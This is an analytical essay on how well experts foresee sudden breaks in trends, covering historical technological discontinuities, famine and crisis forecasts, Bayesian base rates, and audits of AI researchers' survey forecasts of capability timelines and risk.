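A forecast that extends a trend fails when the trend suddenly breaks. To judge what experts say about such breaks, a reader needs to know how often they happen, how often experts warned before one (the hit rate), and how often experts warned when none followed (the false-alarm rate). An and colleagues' data supply all three for recessions. Nobody has comparable figures for new technologies, the fall of states, banking collapses or pandemics. Researchers have a rough estimate of how often technology jumps ahead of its trend, some well-documented cases in which experts foresaw or missed a break, and very little evidence on false alarms.

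### Jumps in technological progress

The main search for such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020. Its researchers gathered candidate inventions from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions. For each one they chose a measurable quantity, such as the speed of a message across the Atlantic, and looked for historical data. They compiled 38 trends in 21 areas.

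They measured a discontinuity by how many years of usual progress arrived at once. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, the 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives a real example. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span of a suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York added more than 500 metres to the record, which equals over 130 years of progress at the earlier rate.

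Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of these trends were noisy or short, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend. By this stricter standard, 12 trends had a jump of more than a hundred years. Ten events produced all of these jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one.

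| Event | Quantity | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
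| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

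On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump this large, or roughly 2% over twenty years. The other 18 trends had no jump of even ten years' progress. They include the energy of particle accelerators, the capacity of telecommunications cables, and American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly before doctors widely used penicillin. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to the method, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two AI trends are too few to show that AI progresses smoothly, and AI advanced in mathematics sooner than most surveyed researchers had expected.

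AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and it offered $50 to $500 for good examples, according to the magazine Discover. It acknowledges this selection and calls its figures a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies that its author expected to be roughly a random selection, and finds big discontinuities in between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%).

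The results also depend on the measure and the assumed trend. Nuclear weapons packed in more energy per unit of weight, a jump equal to thousands of years of progress at the previous rate, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given explosion. The first transatlantic telegraph needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump of 400 years, but the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years if all ships were on the same accelerating growth curve as British warships.

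Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this type averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The base rate for AI therefore depends on which measure of AI is meant. A sudden rise in one test score is much more likely, and much less dangerous, than a sudden rise in what AI can do across the whole economy.

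Grace also noticed that the pace of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect more fast progress, and predicting a return to the old trend would repeat the mistake of demographers who missed turns in birth rates.

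Some of the jumps were foreseeable. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, so anyone following both trends could have predicted that the speed record would jump once a rocket had the range. The jump in superconductors was not foreseeable, because physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. The 1987 material superconducted above 90 kelvin.

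### What experts foresaw

A forecaster may foresee what kind of event is coming without knowing when it will happen or how large it will be. People who argue about whether experts "saw it coming" often fail to distinguish these three things.

Nuclear energy is often cited as an example of both failed and successful foresight. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that experiments had proved hopes of releasing the atom's energy to be "moonshine", as reported in the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933). He was right about the method he was discussing, bombarding atoms with particle beams, which used far more energy than the reactions released. In the same year the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits an atom releases further neutrons (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). According to AI Impacts,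 Szilard had patented the idea and anticipated its use in explosives by 1934, and the British authorities had agreed to keep the patent secret by 1936.

The historian Alex Wellerstein is less impressed, pointing out in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent assumed a reaction nobody had observed. Szilard did not imagine that an atom could split in two, planned to start his search with the wrong elements, and mixed one good idea with many bad ones. Wellerstein sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. A footnote to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* records that on 21 December 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled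 his request.

The other physicists had mainly lacked the discovery of fission. Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. After news of fission spread, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, according to Ord. It became possible to forecast the date and cost of a bomb only after that. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, expected bomb production to start around the end of 1944 and the project to cost $400 million. The first bombs were ready in July 1945, about half a year later than he expected, and the project cost $2 billion, five times his estimate. Wellerstein considers the accuracy of Bush's date partly a coincidence.

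People disagree about how well the CIA foresaw the Soviet collapse of 1991. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said that the agency had failed in its "overriding defining mission" of charting Soviet affairs. Berkowitz and Richelson reply in *The CIA Vindicated* that American analysts fully understood that the Soviet system was in trouble because of its command economy and political repression. The titles of the declassified reports in the CIA's *At Cold War's End* do become more alarming, from "The Challenges Ahead" in December 1988 to "The Soviet System in Crisis" in November 1989. On 17 August 1991, Robert Gates, a White House adviser, told President Bush to take seriously a warning that hardliners might act before a new treaty loosened the union. Hardliners attempted a coup two days later.

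However, a 1985 intelligence estimate had predicted five years of stability in the Soviet Union. Berkowitz and Richelson note that this period ended just before the collapse, so the estimate was not strictly wrong, but a reader in 1985 would hardly have taken it as a warning. The analysts seem to have foreseen a crisis years ahead and a coup attempt days ahead, but not, in the mid-1980s, that the state would cease to exist by the end of 1991. Some of the analysts' defenders also have an interest in the matter. MacEachin, who rejects the charges in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, is a former senior CIA officer, and the CIA published the essay.

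There is less evidence that experts foresaw the banking crisis that began in 2007, even in general terms. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, complains in *Errors, Robustness, and the Fourth Quadrant* that only a few of the hundreds of thousands of professionals involved considered a total collapse of the banking system. He adds that no official forecast came close to the outcome, including those that came with warnings. Taleb was giving his judgement during the crisis rather than counting forecasts, but it agrees with the record of economists before the 2009 recessions.

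Microbiology textbooks had warned of an event like the COVID-19 pandemic twenty years earlier, according to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*. They describe the pandemic as closer to an expected event than to an unforeseeable one, and argue that warning signals became much stronger in the autumn of 2019. But the textbook warnings gave no reason to expect a pandemic in 2020 rather than in 2010 or 2035. Even after the outbreak began, its size was hard to predict, and many early numerical forecasts failed.

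In most of these cases, somebody competent described the kind of event years in advance, so the cases don't suggest that experts usually miss new dangers. Dates and sizes were much harder to predict, and an AI risk estimate with a deadline depends on when an event will happen as well as what kind of event it is.

### Alarms that came to nothing

The best-known false alarm about a global catastrophe is the famine that several writers predicted around 1970. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever emergency measures governments took. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock predicted great famines by 1975 and argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. Famines did occur, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but none came near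 the predicted scale. Food production grew faster than population, largely because farmers adopted high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice.

The warnings can have played only a small part in preventing the famine, since the new wheat was already spreading in India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's book came out. Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies, but William Paddock was an agronomist, so the warnings did not come only from outsiders. If governments had followed the Paddocks' advice, they might have caused the deaths that the Paddocks predicted.

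Only one large body of data bears on how common such errors are among experts. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty countries, all NATO members or partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, too readily judging false statements to be true. People whose job is to watch for threats may therefore see too many. But the judgements were of many kinds, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for predictions of catastrophe. The finding of overconfidence also conflicts with the record of the Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident.

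### Why the cases do not give exact rates

Historians study nuclear weapons because somebody built them. If fission had turned out to release too few neutrons for a chain reaction, few people would now know about Szilard's patent, and nobody would count it as a false alarm. Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and suggests that a visionary may just be "a crank who later turns out to be correct". We can't calculate a false-alarm rate because nobody has a list of all the cranks who turned out to be wrong, or of all the occasions when a break could have come and did not.

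Undated warnings make the problem worse because they can never be proven wrong. Critics will therefore find most of their examples of false alarms among forecasters such as Ehrlich, who predicted how many people would die and in which decade.

It is also unclear what counts as a warning. In early 1939, Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and Fermi answered, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. One auditor could record Fermi's answer as a warning and another as a failure to warn. If any mention by a qualified person counts, experts have foreseen nearly everything, but they have also warned of thousands of disasters that never happened.

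### Combining the three rates

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change a reader's mind if the three rates are known:

Chance of a break after a warning = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose that 2% of comparable situations lead to a break, equivalent to a 0.1% chance per year over twenty years, and that experts warn before 60% of the breaks but also in 20% of the situations without one. Out of 1,000 situations, 20 lead to a break, and experts warn of 12 of them. They also raise false alarms in 196 of the other 980. A break therefore follows 12 of 208 warnings, or 5.8%. A warning nearly triples the probability of a break, but 94% of warnings are false alarms.

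The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumed case | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Break after a warning | Break after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 60% | 20% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Breaks more common | 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| More breaks foreseen | 2% | 90% | 20% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| Fewer false alarms | 2% | 60% | 2% | 38% | 0.8% |
| More false alarms | 2% | 60% | 50% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

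The probability that a danger is real, given a warning, depends most on the false-alarm rate and the base rate. The hit rate matters less because it cannot exceed 100%. Even if experts foresaw every break, the probability would rise only from 5.8% to 9.3%. The false-alarm rate can fall much further, and each halving of it roughly doubles the probability that a rare danger is real. Yet arguments about expert warnings mostly concern the hit rate, with Szilard as an example of foresight and the banking crisis as an example of failure, while there is least evidence about the false-alarm rate.

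When experts give no warning, how much their silence should lower the estimated risk of a sudden break depends mostly on their hit rate, the share of breaks they foresee. Economists foresaw few recessions, so their silence was very weak evidence that none was coming. If experts foresaw 90% of breaks, their silence would lower the estimated risk from 2% to 0.3%.

Experts can also raise their hit rate by warning more often. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrate this with hypothetical curves based roughly on the results of forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters who detect 50% of events would raise false alarms in 16% of cases where no event occurs, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To detect 99% of events, superforecasters would have to raise false alarms in 90% of those cases. With a base rate of 2%, a warning from superforecasters raises the probability of an event to 6% if they detect half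 of events, but to only 2.2% if they detect 99%. A group that has never missed a disaster may therefore provide almost no information, so judging its record requires knowing how often it has warned.

### Taleb and Tetlock on rare extremes

The calculation treats a break as something that either happens or doesn't. Taleb considers that simplification a serious mistake when a few extreme events account for most of the harm. Statisticians call harm distributed this way fat-tailed. The chance that a fat-tailed quantity exceeds a large value x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), and a smaller α means more frequent extremes.

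Past averages are then a poor guide. Taleb (2020) calculates that with α at about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations allow for a normal distribution. He puts pandemics in an even more extreme class, with α below 1, where the average never settles however much data one collects. He concludes that nobody should make single-number forecasts of pandemics, and that for threats to survival, society should demand evidence of no harm instead of waiting for evidence of harm.

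Forecasts of whether an event will happen avoid unstable averages, but in Taleb's view they answer the wrong question. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall would be much larger. The same applies to disasters. The expected size of an event that exceeds some high threshold is about α/(α − 1) times that threshold, which is 1.5 times for an α of 3 and 11 times for an α of 1.1. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the probability of a war with more than a million deaths but disagree more than sevenfold about the expected deaths from such a war. Their Brier scores on the yes-or-no question would not show which of them was right about the deaths.

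Taleb and two co-authors had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because, they said, it was presented as a way to measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer that it was never presented that way. The American tournament avoided very unlikely events because it was meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgements on questions that would soon resolve. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers see better probabilities and preparation for shocks as complementary. Forecasters estimate how likely something is, and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will tolerate to avoid a miss. They also argue that precaution requires probabilities, because governments cannot prepare fully for every imaginable disaster. Without some way to rule out improbable ones, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

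Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, deny that the two programmes are complementary. They argue that skill at estimating the chance of crossing a threshold provides no information about the expected harm beyond it, and that a small error in the probability can become a huge error in the harm. Under their formula, if a forecaster's probability is wrong by a factor of two, the size of the event that matches it is wrong by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 1.4 when α is 2 and 4 when α is 0.5. They also doubt that better probabilities help anyone, and ask what difference it would make to move the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had chosen an example more favourable to their case, in which a president's estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10% after a briefing.

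Taleb's side is right that a probability doesn't measure the size of an event, and the cases of Bush's budget and the early pandemic forecasts support this. On precaution, Tetlock's side has the better argument. Taleb and his co-authors admitted that some risk claims are frivolous and limited their rule to threats that can multiply through a whole system, but deciding which threats can do so still requires judging likelihood. How likely a threat is and how to respond to it are still separate questions, and a more accurate probability would not have settled the disagreement between Szilard and Fermi. In Szilard's account, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a 10% possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

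Taleb's objection applies fully to a question about an AI disaster with "10 million or more" deaths, because the toll could be 10 million or several billion. It applies much less to human extinction, which has a fixed size, so the probability is most of what a reader wants to know. But Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that they do not know how much their methods improve estimates of rare, high-impact events. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say it might take centuries to find out which forecasters of such events are well calibrated.

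## AI researchers' survey predictions checked against events

The AI researchers who estimate extinction risk in AI Impacts' surveys also predict when machines will be able to do particular tasks. Some of those dates have passed, and machines have done a few of the tasks decades before the researchers expected. These predictions are the closest thing to a track record for the people behind the best-known AI risk estimates.

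### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back several decades, and found that more than a third similarly placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but Grace later found that this comparison rested on a misread column in their data.

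Polls of researchers don't show the same pattern. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". One chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose more than fifty. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. At a conference in 2006, 3 of 123 participants expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence in 11 to 25 years, 50 expected it to take more than 50 years, and 50 answered "never".

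In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 poll, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, about 27 years ahead. AI Impacts used a more demanding definition, and its pooled forecasts put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016, about 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Predictions of "15 to 25 years" therefore come mainly from people who publish a date. Someone who expects human-level AI in eighty years has little reason to announce it, so a collection of published predictions will contain too many short ones.

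The researchers who told Michie it would take twenty years or less were wrong. The middle answer, fifty years, pointed to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people would have called ChatGPT the equal of an adult human, but the guess was far better than Simon's. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial". Nobody can score those answers, because they contain no numbers or dates.

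### The 2016 forecasts

The main audit of the AI Impacts surveys, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023), covers the first round. It checks predictions about 32 tasks, such as transcribing speech, folding laundry and writing simple programs. For each task, researchers had estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task was "feasible". AI Impacts counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

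Levermore scored the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Levermore used the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half years because a laboratory might need up to a year to build a feasible system. The median forecasts gave 4 tasks less than a 10% chance of being feasible by then, 20 tasks between 10% and 49%, 7 tasks between 50% and 89%, and 1 task more than 90%. These forecasts imply about 9 successes. Levermore counted 10, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 to reflect vague task descriptions and the possibility that laboratories had not disclosed everything they could do.

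The researchers were therefore nearly right about the overall pace of progress. Their Brier score was 0.19. Since 10 of the 32 tasks happened, giving every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. The researchers beat this baseline by about 12%, even though nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure. They had some ability to tell which tasks would come first, but not much.

Levermore compared the researchers' forecasts with altered versions of the same forecasts. Making every date 1.2 times later raised the score to 0.25, and making it 1.2 times sooner raised it to 0.21. Changes of 1.5 times in either direction gave 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. This last comparison is too favorable to the researchers, because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. Levermore also tried only one shuffle.

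Levermore's rounding of the forecasts also affects the result. Suppose researchers gave a task a 10% chance of being achieved within three years and a 50% chance within ten. A straight line between the two points gives about 24% at five and a half years, but Levermore rounded down to 10%. This raised the squared error from 0.58 to 0.81 if the task was achieved and lowered it from 0.06 to 0.01 if it was not. Levermore estimates that this and another simplification raised the overall Brier score by 5% to 10%, so a more exact method would give about 0.17 or 0.18. Rounding also lowers the expected number of successes from 9 to about 7, so a reader who saw only the rounded figures might wrongly conclude that researchers had underestimated progress.

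Levermore judged that AI had advanced faster than researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in playing games and controlling robots. These errors largely cancelled out in the total score. Levermore was the only judge and described the result as a quick blog post, so the exact score is not very reliable. The audit also ended a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, and it covered only half of the respondents. The other half had given the probability that AI would achieve each task within ten years, and those forecasts came due in 2026. Scoring them would show whether researchers predict better when they give a year or a probability.

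### The missed advance in mathematics

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents, in 2023, and in December 2024 with 1,580 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The table compares some of the forecasts with events. For each task, it gives the year by which the respondents' combined forecast put the chance of success at 50%. It includes two tasks from 2016 because few forecasts from the later rounds have come due.

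| Survey | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Beat the best human players at the game Angry Birds | About 2019 | Late: not reached by early 2023 |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late: not reached by early 2023 |
| 2022 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 | Not reached |
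| 2023 | Build a website that processes payments, from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Reached by 2026 |
| 2023 | Download and fine-tune a language model without help | 2028 or earlier | Reached by 2026 |
| 2023 | Write a song indistinguishable from a popular artist's new work | 2028 or earlier | Arguably reached, but there is no agreed test |
| 2023 | Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not reached |
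| 2023 | Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2045 | Reached in 2026 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |
| December 2024 | The same | About 2054 | Reached in September 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. AI Impacts gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, as examples of long-standing open problems. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054, slightly later than the combined forecast a year before. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI's AI agents solved the prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. A computer has checked the proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open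 problems, so the forecast was not wrong just because one problem was easier than mathematicians had thought.

A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of a solution by 2026. If the yearly chance was constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% after about 29 years, the chance of a solution within the first 21 months was roughly 4%. The combined forecast may have implied a higher chance, since some respondents probably expected a solution much sooner than others. One miss would not show that the researchers were badly calibrated, but they made a related error about publishable theorems, which arrived about 19 years before the date they had given.

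People outside the survey also failed to foresee this. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did predict the advance, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

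A panel of experts in 2025 was more open to the possibility than respondents to the December 2024 survey. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). This milestone was easier because helping human mathematicians counted, so the difference from the earlier survey may come from the question as much as from better judgement.

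The table may exaggerate how often researchers' forecasts are too late. By the end of 2026, a forecast of 2045 can only have been proved too late, because nobody can know it was too early until 2045 has passed without the milestone. So among the milestones that researchers placed far in the future, only those that came early have an actual date so far. Tasks expected within a few years are a fairer test, and in the 2016 round, about as many of them had happened by early 2023 as researchers expected.

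But this selection effect cannot explain the size of the error in mathematics, or why researchers got the order of the tasks so wrong. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry decades before proving publishable theorems. Machines still could not fold laundry at a shop worker's speed in early 2023, and three years later they were solving hundreds of open mathematical problems. Researchers were too pessimistic about work that consists of text, code and symbols but often too optimistic about robots, which is a reason not to conclude that AI generally arrives earlier than they predict.

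### The effect of wording on the dates

In its surveys, AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the same questions. With several hundred people in each group, one group is unlikely to have been much more optimistic than another to begin with, so a large difference between their answers must come mostly from the wording.

In one experiment, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every occupation. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would reach this point for every task by 2047 and for every occupation by 2116. But an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better should be able to do every occupation better, or nearly so. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in every round from 2016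 to 2023.

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap but suggested some possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question concerned only what would be technically possible.

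In a second experiment, half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of the event by a given year. A consistent forecaster who expects a 50% chance in twenty years should also answer 50% when asked about the next twenty years, but the two groups' answers did not match in this way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the unprocessed answers from 2023. When asked when machines would do every task better than humans, the median respondent who named a year gave a 50% chance within twenty years. The median respondent who gave a probability put the chance within twenty years at 30%, and reached 50% only at forty years.

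The inconsistency was larger for occupations. Researchers asked for years gave full automation a 10% chance within forty years and a 50% chance within seventy. Those asked for probabilities gave it only a 10% chance within fifty years. The two groups were otherwise similar, but their forecasts for the next half-century were very different.

The effect is less consistent for individual tasks. Levermore compared the two versions of ten of the 2016 questions. Answers given as probabilities implied later dates than answers given as years for five tasks, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. For example, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a song good enough to reach the top forty gave a median of ten years, but those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

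Nobody has established which version of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so it is reasonable for Grace and colleagues to give both equal weight. But this makes the published date of 2047 a compromise between two groups. The combined forecast was 17 years ahead for respondents who named years and 34 years ahead for those who gave probabilities.

### The 13-year shift

The best-known change between surveys came in 2023, when the combined forecast for machines doing every task better than humans moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year. Between 2016 and 2022, it had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The date for automating all occupations moved even further in 2023, from 2164 to 2116.

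The most likely explanation for the shift is that ChatGPT and GPT-4, both released between the two surveys, changed researchers' minds. Wording does not explain it, because the questions were nearly identical. AI Impacts had invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave answers very similar to the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved to earlier dates, and treats the agreement between methods as a stronger signal. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people using all of these methods were reacting to the same AI systems.

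Researchers' forecast for when machines could do everything moved 13 years earlier, but their forecasts for particular tasks along the way barely changed. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Surprising news in those months could justify a large revision, but this mismatch suggests that researchers did not derive the distant date from the nearer ones, and that it depends partly on a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

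### Combining the answers

The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gave only three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the event. To get a probability for every year, AI Impacts fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points. It then averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fitting method matched two of a respondent's answers and ignored the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Yet replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones made little difference to the combined forecast.

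The choice between a mean and a median mattered much more. Suppose nine researchers give an event a 5% chance by 2050 and a tenth gives it 90%. The mean is 13.5% and the median is 5%. A minority who expect rapid progress pull the mean up for early years, and a minority who doubt the event will ever happen pull it down for late years. The median therefore starts lower than the mean and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain.

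Adamczewski also merged the questions about tasks and occupations. The table shows how far these choices move the results from the 2023 survey.

| Questions and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey responses can put the date with a 50% chance at 2047, 2073 or the early twenty-second century (2110 in Adamczewski's calculation, 2116 in Grace and colleagues'). Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the two questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The reanalysis is most useful for showing how much the methods affect the date, and it does not give a correct date to replace 2047. Adamczewski also found that the result for tasks was reported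 far more widely than the result for occupations, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

The researchers also disagree more than any single date shows. In the merged results, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. For occupations alone, respondents split into two large groups over the years around 2080 to 2100, one giving a chance near 0% and the other near 100%, so the median falls between the groups and reflects almost nobody's view.

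### Who answers

Low response rates are a common objection to these surveys. The 2023 survey's 15% response rate was below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys, but larger invitation lists usually have lower rates, and about 10% is normal for lists of more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts also kept the invitations vague to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about AI risk.

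In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the survey's results, Paul Christiano asked how large the bias could be if worried researchers were, for instance, three times as likely to respond. About 40% of respondents gave a 10% or higher chance of an extremely bad outcome. If that group had been three times as likely to respond, its true share among the invited researchers would be about 18%, which is much lower but still nearly one in five. AI Impacts found no sign of a bias near this size, although it could compare respondents with non-respondents only on characteristics such as citations. One participant in the discussion suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying each $100, which would probably give a smaller but more representative set of answers.

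The 2012–13 poll shows how much the choice of group can matter. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups, two of which had attended conferences the pair had organised or hosted.

| Group | Response rate | Median year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
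| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% | 2050 | 6% |

The groups' median dates were within ten years of one another, but their average risk estimates differed by as much as a factor of four. The two conference groups supplied about two-thirds of the answers, so they strongly influenced the overall mean of 18%. The two smaller groups had only 26 and 29 respondents, so the exact figures are uncertain.

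In 2023, researchers who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than those who had taken theirs elsewhere. The mix of countries among respondents can therefore shift the combined date by several years, even if everyone invited is equally willing to answer.

### What unstable dates imply for risk estimates

The instability in timing forecasts also affects any risk estimate with a deadline. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction once machines can do everything humans can, and that extinction would come soon after. The combined forecast for tasks gives a little over a 50% chance of such machines by 2051, so the risk of extinction by then is about 5%. The forecast for occupations gives a 20% chance, so the risk is 2%. The two risks differ only because the timing question was worded differently. An estimate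 with no deadline avoids this problem.

It is less clear whether wording affects the risk answers as strongly. The medians on the four risk questions in 2023 were all 5% or 10%, which AI Impacts treats as a sign that the answers are robust. But the questions differed mainly in which event they described. Respondents answered all four with a percentage, so comparing them does not test the change in answer format that doubled the forecast time to human-level AI.

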